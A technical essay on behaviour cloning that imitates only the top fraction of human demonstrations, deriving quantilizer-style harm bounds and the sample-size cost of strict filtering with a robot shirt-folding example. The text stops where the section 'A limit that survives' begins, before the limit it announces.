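# The sample-size cost of imitating only the best fraction of human demonstrations

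## Imitating the top fraction of demonstrations and what it guarantees

Imitation learning trains a model to do a task using recordings of people doing it. The most common form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the action a demonstrator took from the situation they faced. *Learning from the Best* (2026) calls behaviour cloning the dominant approach to teaching robots to handle objects.

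Behaviour cloning reproduces poor demonstrations along with good ones. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) notes that human operators differ a good deal in skill, and a model that reproduced all of them exactly would perform at their average. One remedy is to score the recordings, keep the best fraction and clone only those. The resulting model can do better than the average person, and its training data still contains only things that people did. This selection also mathematically limits harm, since no harmful act can be more than ten times as common in the top tenth of human behaviour as it is among people in general. The drawback is that keeping only the top tenth discards nine recordings in ten, which leaves much less data for training.

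### From recordings to a trained model

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to fold T-shirts. Operators fold shirts by remote control while the laboratory records what the cameras saw and how the operators moved the arm. It collects a pool of N = 10,000 such recordings, or demonstrations. The laboratory then scores each demonstration, for example by how quickly the operator finished, and keeps the best-scoring fraction p, the kept fraction. With p = 0.1, the kept number n = pN is 1,000. The laboratory trains a model by behaviour cloning on only those 1,000 demonstrations.

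Current robotics projects work in much this way, with various scores. *CuraEval* (2026) mentions two such projects. JoyAI-RA 0.5 scores motion by its frequency content and jerkiness, and WARP-RM sorts demonstrations of T-shirt folding into quality tiers by how long they took. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) explicitly ranks the demonstrations, discards the worst fraction, and gives the rest to any learning algorithm. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents from logged experience, call this procedure top-% behaviour cloning and usually use the return, the total reward collected over an episode, as the score. The letter ρ stands for the discarded fraction in *An Efficient Metric*, but for the kept fraction in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022).

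### Quantilizers

The safety argument for selection comes from separate work on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise an imperfect measure of what their operators want. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that causes a crash because its goal doesn't penalise one. A quantilizer draws an action at random from the top fraction p of some trusted distribution, ranked by expected score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. The trusted distribution might be the actions open to the system, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. In that case, the quantilizer behaves like a person at p = 1 and approaches the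 highest-scoring thing that any person would do as p shrinks towards zero.

Running a quantilizer literally requires a distribution of human actions to sample from, and nobody can write one down. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), considers the natural substitute of training a generative model on human actions, sampling from it many times, and returning the best sample. The system has to draw and score about a hundred candidates for every decision to get an action from the top 1 per cent, and Jermyn doubts that the improvement is worth the computation. A reader commenting on the post suggests avoiding this repeated sampling by training a student model on filtered data.

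In filtered imitation, the designer filters the demonstrations once, before training, and afterwards a single draw from the trained model replaces drawing a hundred times and ranking the results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, already describes quantilization this way, with an agent that ranks the demonstrations by a proxy reward and imitates those in the top quantile.

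Filtered imitation partly answers the complaint that quantilizers are only theoretical. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train one as an open problem. Laboratories can use filtered imitation today, though its product only approximates a quantilizer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a separate objection, that quantilizers are likely to lose too much performance because they limit their planning everywhere, not just where it is dangerous. This objection also applies to filtered imitation. With p = 0.001, even perfect training only reproduces the best one in a thousand human attempts, which is plenty for folding shirts but may be far too little for a task that no person can do.

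### The bound and its proof

Write μ for the human distribution, the probability distribution over behaviours from which the demonstrations came. A behaviour x here means a whole episode, from the first movement to the last. Let A be the set of top-scoring behaviours, chosen so that a person's behaviour falls in A with probability p. The selected distribution μ_p is the human distribution restricted to A and rescaled to sum to one:

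μ_p(x) = μ(x)/p for x in A, and μ_p(x) = 0 for every other x.

It follows at once that μ_p(x) is never more than μ(x)/p. Selection multiplies the probability of a behaviour by 1/p or by zero. (If several behaviours tie at the threshold, the designer keeps only part of their probability, and the ceiling of 1/p still holds.)

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the number of shirts torn. Its expected value under the selected distribution is the sum of μ(x)c(x)/p over the behaviours in A. Extending that sum to all behaviours can only add terms that are zero or positive, so

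expected cost under μ_p ≤ (1/p) × expected cost under μ.

This selection guarantee holds however accurate the score is, because the proof uses only the size of the set A, not the reason a behaviour belongs to it. The expected cost can rise at most tenfold for p = 0.1 and at most a hundredfold for p = 0.01, which are the figures MIRI gives for Taylor's result.

The same arithmetic applies to the recordings. If operators tore 10 shirts in the pool of 10,000 demonstrations, at most 10 of the 1,000 kept can show a torn shirt, so selection can raise the rate from 0.1 per cent to at most 1 per cent. That worst case requires all ten accidents to be among the fastest 1,000 folds, which is plausible because hurrying can tear cloth. If tearing were unrelated to speed, selection would leave the rate unchanged on average, and if careful operators were also the fast ones, the rate would fall.

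Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher average score under the same guarantee. To guarantee that no non-negative cost rises to more than 1/p times its human level, a strategy must give each behaviour at most 1/p times its human probability. Otherwise, a cost attached only to an over-represented behaviour would break the guarantee. Within that limit, a strategy maximises the average score by giving the best behaviour its full allowance, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This produces the selected distribution.

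### How far selection moves behaviour

The guarantee has an equivalent form in terms of divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, the most widely used measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over behaviours x drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A stricter measure, the maximum log-ratio, is the largest value of log(P(x)/Q(x)) for any behaviour x that P can produce.

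The two divergences are equal for the selected distribution μ_p. Every behaviour in A has μ_p(x)/μ(x) = 1/p, so the logarithm of the ratio is log(1/p) wherever μ_p puts any probability. The divergences of μ_p from μ are the average and the maximum of this logarithm, so both equal log(1/p), the divergence budget that exact selection uses. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives the general result that when P is Q conditioned on an event, every Rényi divergence of P from Q, including these two, equals minus the logarithm of the event's probability.

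The KL divergence is generally smaller than the maximum log-ratio, and can be far smaller. Suppose people show a behaviour once in a million episodes, and a model shows it once in a hundred but otherwise acts like a person. The KL divergence of the model from people is about 0.08 nats, less than the 0.11 nats from selection at p = 0.9. But the maximum log-ratio is 9.2 nats, and the expected cost is ten thousand times higher if only the rare behaviour incurs it. Capping the expected cost therefore requires capping the maximum log-ratio, which exact selection does but a small KL divergence alone does not.

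### Conditions on the guarantee

The cost must never be negative, and this matters more than it might seem to. Carey splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the score measures, and an implicit reward, which it leaves out. Suppose that human behaviour has an average implicit reward of at least −k, and that no behaviour has an implicit reward above c. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to show that the selected distribution then has an average implicit reward of at least

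−k/p − c(1 − p)/p.

When c = 0, the score can only overstate how good a behaviour is, so the second term is zero and the ordinary guarantee remains. At p = 0.1, the worst case is then a loss of 10k, which grows to 10k + 9c if behaviours can also have hidden benefits of up to c. Suppose some operators tear shirts while slower ones stop to remove stains, so that the unmeasured effects look harmless on average. Selecting for speed can drop the operators who remove stains and keep those who tear shirts. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee disappears, and Carey proves that only imitating the whole human distribution then has any guarantee.

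The bound also depends on what counts as one behaviour. If a laboratory kept the top tenth separately at each of ten independent decisions, a particular sequence of ten could become up to ten billion times as likely as it was among people. As van Erven and Harremoës explain, the divergences of independent choices add up, so ten selections at 2.3 nats each total 23 nats. Scoring whole episodes avoids this compounding within an episode. Across episodes, the effect depends on the harm. Torn shirts accumulate, so their expected total still rises by at most a factor of 1/p, but a harm that needs an unusual combination of episodes can become more likely by a much larger factor. This helps explain why, by MIRI's account, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

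The factor can also vary with the starting situation. Suppose half the shirts are small and half are large, and the fastest tenth of the pool contains 19 per cent of the small-shirt demonstrations but only 1 per cent of the large-shirt ones. The overall factor is still 10, but for large shirts the robot is imitating the top hundredth of human behaviour, so the factor there is 100. The robot will still meet large shirts half the time. For this reason, *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* includes a coverage condition in its analysis of top-% behaviour cloning, which sets a minimum probability, from every state, that the demonstrator's return clears the threshold. A designer can also rank small and large shirts separately, which restores the factor of 10 for each.

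### The margin

How small a fraction a designer can afford depends on how much harm is acceptable. Let E be the expected cost when people do the task and T the most that the designer will tolerate. Cost can rise by a factor of T/E before it reaches the limit, so the largest tolerable divergence, measured as a maximum log-ratio, is log(T/E). Selection uses up log(1/p) of it. What remains is the margin:

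margin = log(T/E) − log(1/p).

In the shirt example, E is 0.001, or one torn shirt in a thousand. Suppose the laboratory will accept one in fifty, so T is 0.02. The tolerable divergence is then log 20, or 3.00 nats. Keeping the top tenth uses 2.30 nats and leaves a margin of 0.69, enough for the tear rate to double once more. The margin reaches zero at p = E/T = 0.05. Below that fraction, the guarantee no longer rules out a tear rate above the limit, although the actual rate may still be lower.

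The formula depends on a good estimate of E. Ten torn shirts in 10,000 recordings are enough for a usable estimate. If a harm never occurs in 10,000 recordings, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the human rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the designer can tolerate no more than one such event in a million, the recordings alone cannot establish any margin, even at p = 1.

The table below lists the divergence budget and the number of demonstrations that remain from a pool of N = 10,000. The last column uses the tear rates above.

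| Kept fraction p | Divergence budget log(1/p), nats | Largest possible rise in expected cost | Kept number n | Margin in the shirt example, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 times | 5,000 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 times | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 times | 100 | −1.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 times | 10 | −3.91 |

From the first row to the last, the divergence budget grows tenfold and the number of demonstrations kept falls by a factor of 500. Each additional nat removes about 63 per cent of the remaining demonstrations. A larger pool helps, but the laboratory would have to record a million demonstrations to keep 1,000 at p = 0.001. Pools of human demonstrations are often much smaller than 10,000. The largest of Carey's three held 3,835 episodes, of which the top 1 per cent is 38.

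The number of demonstrations kept does not appear in the proof, which concerns the selected distribution μ_p. But the laboratory deploys the learned policy, the model trained on n demonstrations. This policy only approximates μ_p and, as Carey points out, may perform worse than the guarantee. At p = 0.001, the laboratory would be relying on ten recordings for a good approximation.

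## How imitation error grows as the kept set shrinks

The estimation error is the gap between the learned policy and the selected distribution. It depends on the number of demonstrations kept, n = pN, so stricter filtering of the same pool increases it. In the simplest case the error is proportional to 1/n, so keeping a tenth of the demonstrations makes it ten times larger. Rare situations, long tasks and continuous movements can make the error much larger still, while more consistent demonstrations can offset part of the increase.

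### The regular case

Suppose the model has d adjustable parameters, and some setting of them reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Statisticians call such a model well specified. Training usually looks for the setting under which the kept demonstrations are most probable. When n is much larger than d, the expected KL divergence between the selected distribution and the learned policy is then about

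d/(2n) = d/(2pN) nats.

A model with one parameter shows where this comes from. Suppose the model only has to learn how often operators fold the left sleeve first. The true share is q, and the model's estimate q̂ is the share among the n kept demonstrations. For small errors, the KL divergence is about (q̂ − q)²/(2q(1 − q)). The average of (q̂ − q)² is q(1 − q)/n, so q(1 − q) cancels and leaves 1/(2n). With more parameters, the same cancellation happens and each parameter contributes 1/(2n).

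The table below uses d = 100 and N = 10,000. Its last column gives an upper bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

| Kept fraction p | Kept number n | Expected KL error d/(2n), nats | Limit on total variation distance |
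|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 5 | none |

As p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the divergence budget log(1/p) only triples, from 2.3 to 6.9 nats, while the estimation error grows a hundredfold. The last two rows are rough estimates because the formula assumes many more demonstrations than parameters. Ten demonstrations cannot determine 100 parameters, so the figure of 5 nats suggests a large error but does not reliably estimate its size.

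Neural networks that control robots have millions of parameters, far more than the number of demonstrations, and still learn something. For them, d is better understood as a measure of how complicated the behaviour is to learn than as a literal count of parameters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives a similar rate without assuming a very large sample. For policies with d parameters that enter linearly, it bounds the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, by order d/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

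If no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the selected distribution, some error remains no matter how many demonstrations the laboratory keeps. Filtering can create this problem. Whether an episode ranks in the top tenth depends on the whole episode, so what the best operators do next may depend on how the fold has gone so far. A model that receives only the current camera image cannot reproduce that dependence.

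### Uncertainty in the cut-off

The fraction p is slightly uncertain. A laboratory can keep exactly the best tenth of its recordings, but its cut-off score is only an estimate of the score that a tenth of human behaviour exceeds. If the pool contains unusually many fast folds, the cut-off is too strict.

The true share of human behaviour above the cut-off has a relative standard deviation of √((1 − p)/n), which is about 1/√n when p is small. With N = 10,000, that is 3 per cent when 1,000 demonstrations remain, 10 per cent when 100 remain and 32 per cent when ten remain. With ten, the true share lies between about 0.0005 and 0.0018 with 95 per cent probability, so selection multiplies the probability of a top-scoring behaviour by between 540 and 1,800, instead of exactly 1,000.

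These errors shift the divergence budget by about 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 nats. The d/(2n) rate for imitation error still holds because, given the cut-off, the kept demonstrations are independent draws from the human behaviour above it. With d = 100, the cut-off error is smaller than the imitation error for small kept sets, but it shrinks only as 1/√n and becomes the larger of the two above about 2,500 kept demonstrations. A designer can allow for the cut-off error by reducing the margin by two standard errors, or 0.06 nats at n = 1,000.

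### Missing situations

Some situations may not appear in the kept demonstrations at all. If a situation arises in 1 per cent of demonstrations, the probability that *n* demonstrations all lack it is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.00004 for 1,000 demonstrations, 0.37 for 100 and 0.90 for 10.

With n demonstrations, the situations that contribute most to this problem have a frequency of about 1/n, because more common ones nearly always appear in the data and much rarer ones hardly ever come up when the robot is working. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adds up the contributions and shows that, if there are S possible situations, the ones that no demonstration contains have an expected total frequency of at most 4S/(9n). For 50 situations, this limit is 0.2 per cent with 10,000 demonstrations, 2 per cent with 1,000 and 22 per cent with 100.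 With ten, it is above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

Selection can also make a situation rarer in the data than in the world. Suppose 1 per cent of shirts arrive inside out, and turning them takes so long that only 1 per cent of demonstrations with these shirts are among the fastest tenth of the pool. A pool of 10,000 demonstrations contains about 100 inside-out shirts, of which the laboratory keeps about one. The chance that it keeps none is 37 per cent, even though 1,000 demonstrations remain. The robot will still meet an inside-out shirt about once in every hundred episodes.

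A gap in the data does not always cause a failure, because a neural network may handle an unfamiliar situation well if it resembles familiar ones. A model that treats every situation separately can only guess in unfamiliar situations. In situations the demonstrations cover, it takes only the actions they show. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) construct tasks where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, at least half of all datasets lack an action that such a model needs to come within ε of the demonstrator's average reward. Trial-and-error practice that runs the cloned policy does not fill this gap, because the policy never tries the missing action.

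### Filtering across several tasks

Missing situations become a systematic problem when one pool covers tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the 10,000 demonstrations cover ten kinds of laundry, with 1,000 of each. Folding a pair of socks takes ten seconds, and folding a fitted sheet takes three minutes. If the laboratory ranks all the demonstrations by time and keeps the fastest 1,000, it may keep only sock demonstrations. The coverage condition in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* fails here because nobody can fold a fitted sheet fast enough to meet the cut-off.

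Dividing each demonstration's time by the average for that kind of laundry puts socks and sheets on a common scale, but the kinds whose times vary most will then take up most of the top tenth. Ranking each kind separately solves this and keeps 100 demonstrations of every kind.

With K equally common tasks, only pN/K demonstrations remain for each. Keeping 100 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks at p = 0.01 therefore requires a pool of a million. If every kind of laundry needed its own 100 parameters, the error for each at p = 0.1 would be 100/(2 × 100) = 0.5 nats, ten times the error for a single task with the whole pool. The actual error is probably smaller, because a model can reuse much of what it learns across tasks, such as how to grip cloth.

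A laboratory can divide the pool only so finely. No two shirts land on the table in exactly the same way, so grouping demonstrations by exact starting position would leave one in each group, with no top tenth to select. Each group has to be broad enough to contain several demonstrations that can be ranked, and these will still differ somewhat in difficulty.

### How errors accumulate over a long task

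Folding a shirt takes many small movements, and one wrong movement can put the cloth into a state that no demonstration contains, where the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell gave the classic analysis of this problem in 2010. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and let ε be the average probability per step that the model acts differently from the demonstrator, measured in the situations the demonstrator meets. If each step is worth at most one point, the model loses at most min{H, εH²} points.

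Rajaraman and colleagues explain the squared horizon with a short calculation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the model never recovers and loses all H − t + 1 remaining points. With 100 steps and one mistake per thousand decisions, the expected loss is about 4.9 points. It would be 0.1 if each mistake lost only the point for its own step.

To work out how ε depends on the amount of data, they assume S possible situations at each step and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation at the same step. The clone can then go wrong only in situations that no demonstration covers, so ε is at most 4S/(9n) on average. The loss is therefore at most of order SH²/n, or SH²/(pN) after filtering. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the bound gains a factor of log n.

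For 50 situations and 100 steps, the limit is about 22 points out of 100 when the laboratory keeps all 10,000 demonstrations. At p = 0.1, it exceeds 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on SH²/n by more than a constant factor in general, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice during n practice episodes. In their worst case, any wrong action leads to a dead end, and many starting situations are so rare that n demonstrations often miss them. A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, for example from a simulator, can reduce the rate to SH^(3/2)/n, a tenfold improvement for 100 steps.

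Foster and colleagues reach a much less pessimistic result for models that use the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural networks do. Suppose there are M candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's average loss is at most

8R log(2M/δ)/n.

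The number of steps does not appear in the bound because the proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. It counts an episode as lost if the clone ever acts differently from the demonstrator, which reduces the reward by at most R. Up to the first difference, both take the same actions and so face the same situations. The probability of a difference is therefore the same whether the clone or the demonstrator is in control, and the proof does not depend on how the clone behaves in unfamiliar situations.

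With 12 million candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 160R/n. This is 1.6 per cent of the maximum reward when there are 10,000 demonstrations, 16 per cent when there are 1,000, and more than the maximum when there are 100.

The two results are consistent because the growth of the loss depends on the policy and the reward. If a model learns a separate policy for every step, the logarithm of M grows in proportion to H, and if the total reward also grows with H, the loss grows with the square of H. With parameters shared across steps, the loss grows only linearly with H, or not at all if the maximum total reward is fixed. Foster and colleagues tested this by cloning trained neural networks over episodes of different lengths, with the total reward rescaled so that it did not grow. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or the Atari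 game Beamrider. They did increase it in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which the theory allows because longer strings need a more complicated policy.

A pool of human demonstrations mixes the habits of several people, so even its top tenth is rarely deterministic. For demonstrators who act partly at random, the main term of Foster and colleagues' bound is proportional to

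σ√(log(M/δ)/n),

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the final reward. Keeping a tenth of the pool then multiplies the main term by √10, or 3.2, instead of 10. This is not good news, since the term is larger to begin with and shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. Foster and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate is unavoidable in general.

### Continuous actions

All these results depend on the clone matching the demonstrator exactly most of the time. It can do this when choosing a word or a chess move, but not when setting a continuous quantity such as the angle of a robot's elbow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples reduce the average error to about 1/n, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Without exact matches, the clone's performance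 depends on whether small deviations die out or grow.

Deviations can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances fade if the robot does nothing. In control problems constructed to show this, the demonstrations are consistent with two different systems. A response that corrects a sideways disturbance in one system amplifies it in the other. The demonstrations contain no sideways disturbances, so the clone cannot learn from them which system is the real one. Any smooth, deterministic policy that fits the demonstrations will amplify disturbances in at least one of the two systems, and the clone's own small errors create those disturbances.

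In these problems, a learner can reduce the error on the demonstrator's own path to order n^(−s/k), where k is the number of dimensions of the function it has to learn and s is the function's smoothness. When the policy runs for H steps, the error is at least of order 1.05^H × n^(−s/k), up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. With s = 2 and k = 4, keeping a tenth of the pool multiplies the initial error by 3.2. At 5 per cent growth per step, error takes about 24 steps to increase that much, so a policy trained on the kept tenth reaches any given level of error about 24 steps sooner.

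If the system is unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, the error grows by a factor of 2^H over H steps in the worst case, for every method that learns from demonstrations alone. Over twenty steps, that factor is about a million. In the same example, compensating for it would take about a trillion times as many demonstrations.

These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid them. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only about linearly with the length of the task. Filtering for speed may reduce that spread. A fold in which the cloth slipped and the operator recovered is slow, so filtering tends to discard it, along with its example of how to recover.

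The form of the policy also affects how error grows. In simulations of one of the stable problems, ordinary cloning did worse than sending the system random noise. Its performance got worse during training even as its prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell, so choosing p by that prediction error could mislead a designer. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time avoided the exponential growth in error.

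Many robots also have low-level controllers that hold the arm to a commanded position. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues show in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* that if such controllers correct small deviations, and training adds a suitable amount of noise to the data, errors at successive steps add up instead of multiplying. Under those conditions, the effect of a smaller n is much closer to what it is in the regular case.

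### High returns that demonstrators rarely reach

An alternative to discarding the lower-scoring demonstrations is to train on all of them and label each with its return. At deployment, the designer asks the model for a high return. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* analyses this method. Leaving aside constants and any limits of the model itself, the loss from finite data is at most of order

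(C/α) × H² × (log(M/δ)/N)^(1/4).

Here α is the lowest probability, from any situation, that the demonstrator reaches the target return. C is an upper bound on how much more often the ideal return-conditioned policy visits any situation than the demonstrator does.

The bound depends on the whole pool N instead of pN, but it still grows as the target return gets rarer. If only the top fraction p of episodes reaches the target, α can be no larger than p. A target that is ten times rarer therefore makes the bound at least ten times larger. Offsetting this would take 10,000 times as many demonstrations, because the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of N. The number actually needed may be smaller, since it is unclear whether the fourth root is necessary. The paper's results for top-% behaviour cloning have essentially the same form, with pN in place of N and with α as the lowest probability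 of clearing the cut-off. Keeping a tenth of the pool therefore raises the data term by a further factor of 1.8.

In one example from the paper, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, H. The first choice leads to one of two branches. The rewarding action earns 1 point per step in the good branch and half a point in the bad one, but demonstrators take it only 10 per cent of the time in the good branch, against 50 per cent in the bad one. Most high returns therefore come from the bad branch. A return above H/2 is possible only in the good branch, and finding one takes about 10^(H/2) demonstrations, or ten billion for a 20-step task.

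Experiments show a similar limit. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that actual performance follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the dataset and drops sharply beyond it.

Selecting demonstrations by outcome also selects for luck, and no amount of data corrects this. Suppose half the operators use a safe method that always scores 0.9, and the other half gamble on a method that scores 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The top 5 per cent of episodes are then all successful gambles. A perfect clone of the operators who produced them gambles every time and scores 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool. Its episodes do not follow the selected distribution because it copies the operators' actions but cannot reproduce their luck. This error is zero when the same actions always have the same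 result, but otherwise it can grow in proportion to 1/α.

The table below compares the bounds. The last column gives how each bound changes when p falls from 1 to 0.1, ignoring logarithms and upper limits on the loss.

| Analysis | Main assumptions | Error | Effect of keeping a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular case | Well-specified model, n much larger than d | d/(2n) | 10 times |
| Ross and Bagnell | Deterministic demonstrator, error ε per step | εH² | 10 times if ε is proportional to 1/n |
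| Rajaraman and colleagues | S situations, separate policy for each step | SH²/n | 10 times |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic | Demonstrator among M candidate policies | 8R log(2M/δ)/n | 10 times |
| Foster and colleagues, stochastic | Demonstrator among M candidate policies | σ√(log(M/δ)/n), main term | 3.2 times |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Continuous actions, smooth and simple policy, worst case | At least 1.05^H × n^(−s/k) | 10^(s/k) times |
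| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system | Continuous actions, any policy, worst case | At least 2^H × n^(−s/k) | 10^(s/k) times |
| *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* | Whole pool, target return reached with probability α | (C/α)H²(log(M/δ)/N)^(1/4) | 10 times if α falls tenfold |

### Consistency of the kept demonstrations

The best demonstrations may well be easier to learn from than the others, which the effects in the last column don't account for. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh argue in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that a dataset is good if the policy cloned from it stays in situations that the demonstrations cover. The policy is more likely to do so when demonstrators are consistent, taking the same action in the same situation.

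Suppose a model has to learn the average position at which operators grip a sleeve. Its error is about the spread of their grips divided by √n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Keeping only the best tenth of the demonstrations multiplies this error by about 3.2 if the spread stays the same. To keep the error from growing, the spread among the best tenth must be about 3.2 times smaller than in the full set.

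The d/(2n) rate does not reflect the benefit of more consistent demonstrations. KL divergence measures error relative to the spread of the demonstrations, so halving both leaves it unchanged. For a given n, the divergence falls only if consistent behaviour also takes fewer parameters to model. In Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic demonstrators, consistency reduces σ, and a fully consistent demonstrator restores the faster 1/n rate.

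Belkhale and colleagues tested the effect by adding noise to the actions of scripted demonstrators in two tasks: moving a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg with a robot arm. With 1,000 demonstrations of the first task and 200 of the second, moderate noise did little harm and sometimes helped, since it exposed the model to more situations. The noise did much more damage when the datasets were cut to 10 and 50 demonstrations, because the model had too few examples to average it out. Consistency therefore matters most for the small datasets that strict filtering produces.

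Another comparison covered human operators of different skill on the nut task and a can-lifting task. Every demonstration was successful, but the clones' success rates differed widely.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Clone's success, nut | Clone's success, can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 200 | 58% | 96% |
| Better | 100 | 36% | 56% |
| Okay | 100 | 12% | 40% |
| Worse | 100 | 2% | 22% |

Consistency probably doesn't fully explain these differences. On the nut task, the worse operators took 350 steps on average and the better ones 190, so their clones also had more opportunities to fail. The measured action variance doesn't follow the operator ranking either, at 0.062 for the better operators, 0.099 for the okay ones and 0.061 for the worse ones. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure, which is computed one step at a time, doesn't capture how the worse operators mixed strategies,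 for example by gripping different parts of the nut. A filtered dataset could have the same problem, because the fastest folds might come from several incompatible techniques.

The first two rows show roughly how much a smaller dataset reduces success. Both datasets come from skilled operators and partly overlap, so much of the difference between their results is probably due to size. Going from 200 demonstrations to 100 reduced success by 22 percentage points on the nut task and 40 on the can task. Going from better to okay operators, with the number of demonstrations unchanged, reduced it by 24 and 16 points. Halving the data therefore reduced success about as much as using less skilled operators on the nut task, and more than twice as much on the can task.

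## Whether estimation error can outweigh the selection guarantee

Training keeps the learned policy close to the selected distribution μ_p, but not in the sense the selection guarantee requires, so the factor of 1/p does not carry over to the learned policy. A weaker limit still applies, with one part from selection and another from estimation error. For sufficiently rare harms, the estimation error is the larger part, however much the laboratory filters.

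### The direction of the divergence

Behaviour cloning trains the learned policy π to make the kept demonstrations as probable as possible, which amounts to making KL(μ_p‖π) small. This divergence is an average over behaviours drawn from μ_p, but the guarantee depends on how large the ratio π(x)/μ_p(x) can become. The ratio is largest for behaviours that μ_p rarely or never produces, and these contribute almost nothing to the average.

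Suppose a model assigns 1 per cent of its probability to something the selected operators never do, and otherwise copies them perfectly. Every kept demonstration becomes 1 per cent less probable, so the training loss rises by −log(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. The rise is the same whether the 1 per cent goes to a slightly crooked fold or to an arm swinging into the operator. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖μ_p), is infinite because μ_p gives that behaviour zero probability.

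The divergence in the direction that training controls is also only 0.01 nats in the first section's example, where a model shows a behaviour ten thousand times as often as people do.

A designer can't train on the safer direction, KL(learner‖expert), using demonstrations alone. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that the learner has no access to the expert's policy, so it can evaluate only KL(expert‖learner) from recordings. If none of the 1,000 kept episodes shows the robot swinging its arm into someone, the designer still can't tell from them whether the true probability of that accident is one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

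The designer also cannot measure estimation error in nats and subtract it from the margin, because KL divergences do not add up from one policy to the next. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A trusted policy never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate it takes that action with probability ε/2. A third policy copies the model exactly. The trusted policy's divergence from the model is below ε and the third policy's is zero, but the third policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

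### Acts that no person performs

Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability δ > 0 to an action that people never take, there is no limit to how badly it can perform. Suppose the hidden cost is M for that action and zero for every other. People then have an average hidden cost of zero, which satisfies any condition on human behaviour, while the strategy has an expected cost of δM. However small δ is, increasing M can make this cost arbitrarily large.

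Almost every cloned model meets the condition of this theorem. Networks that choose among discrete actions usually end in a softmax, a function that converts scores into probabilities and never outputs exactly zero. The clones in Carey's own experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, also meet the condition. The human players could push each of the robot's three joints with a force of −1, 0 or 1, but the clones applied the average of the predicted pushes, which might be 0.4, a force no player could have used. A fractional push is presumably harmless, but one can't confirm that from the demonstrations.

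A cap on cost removes the problem in principle. If no episode can cost more than C, acts without human precedent add at most C times their probability to the expected cost. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, doubt that such caps are realistic. People tolerate many events that happen one time in ten, but they keep most devastating events well below 1 per cent, so the more rarely humans let an event happen, the worse it may be. A small training loss still allows an event's probability to rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent, which should cause far more concern than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

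### A limit that survives

Training still limits the probability of a harmful event, but not how much harm the event does. The limit below is derived from standard inequalities and is not a published theorem.

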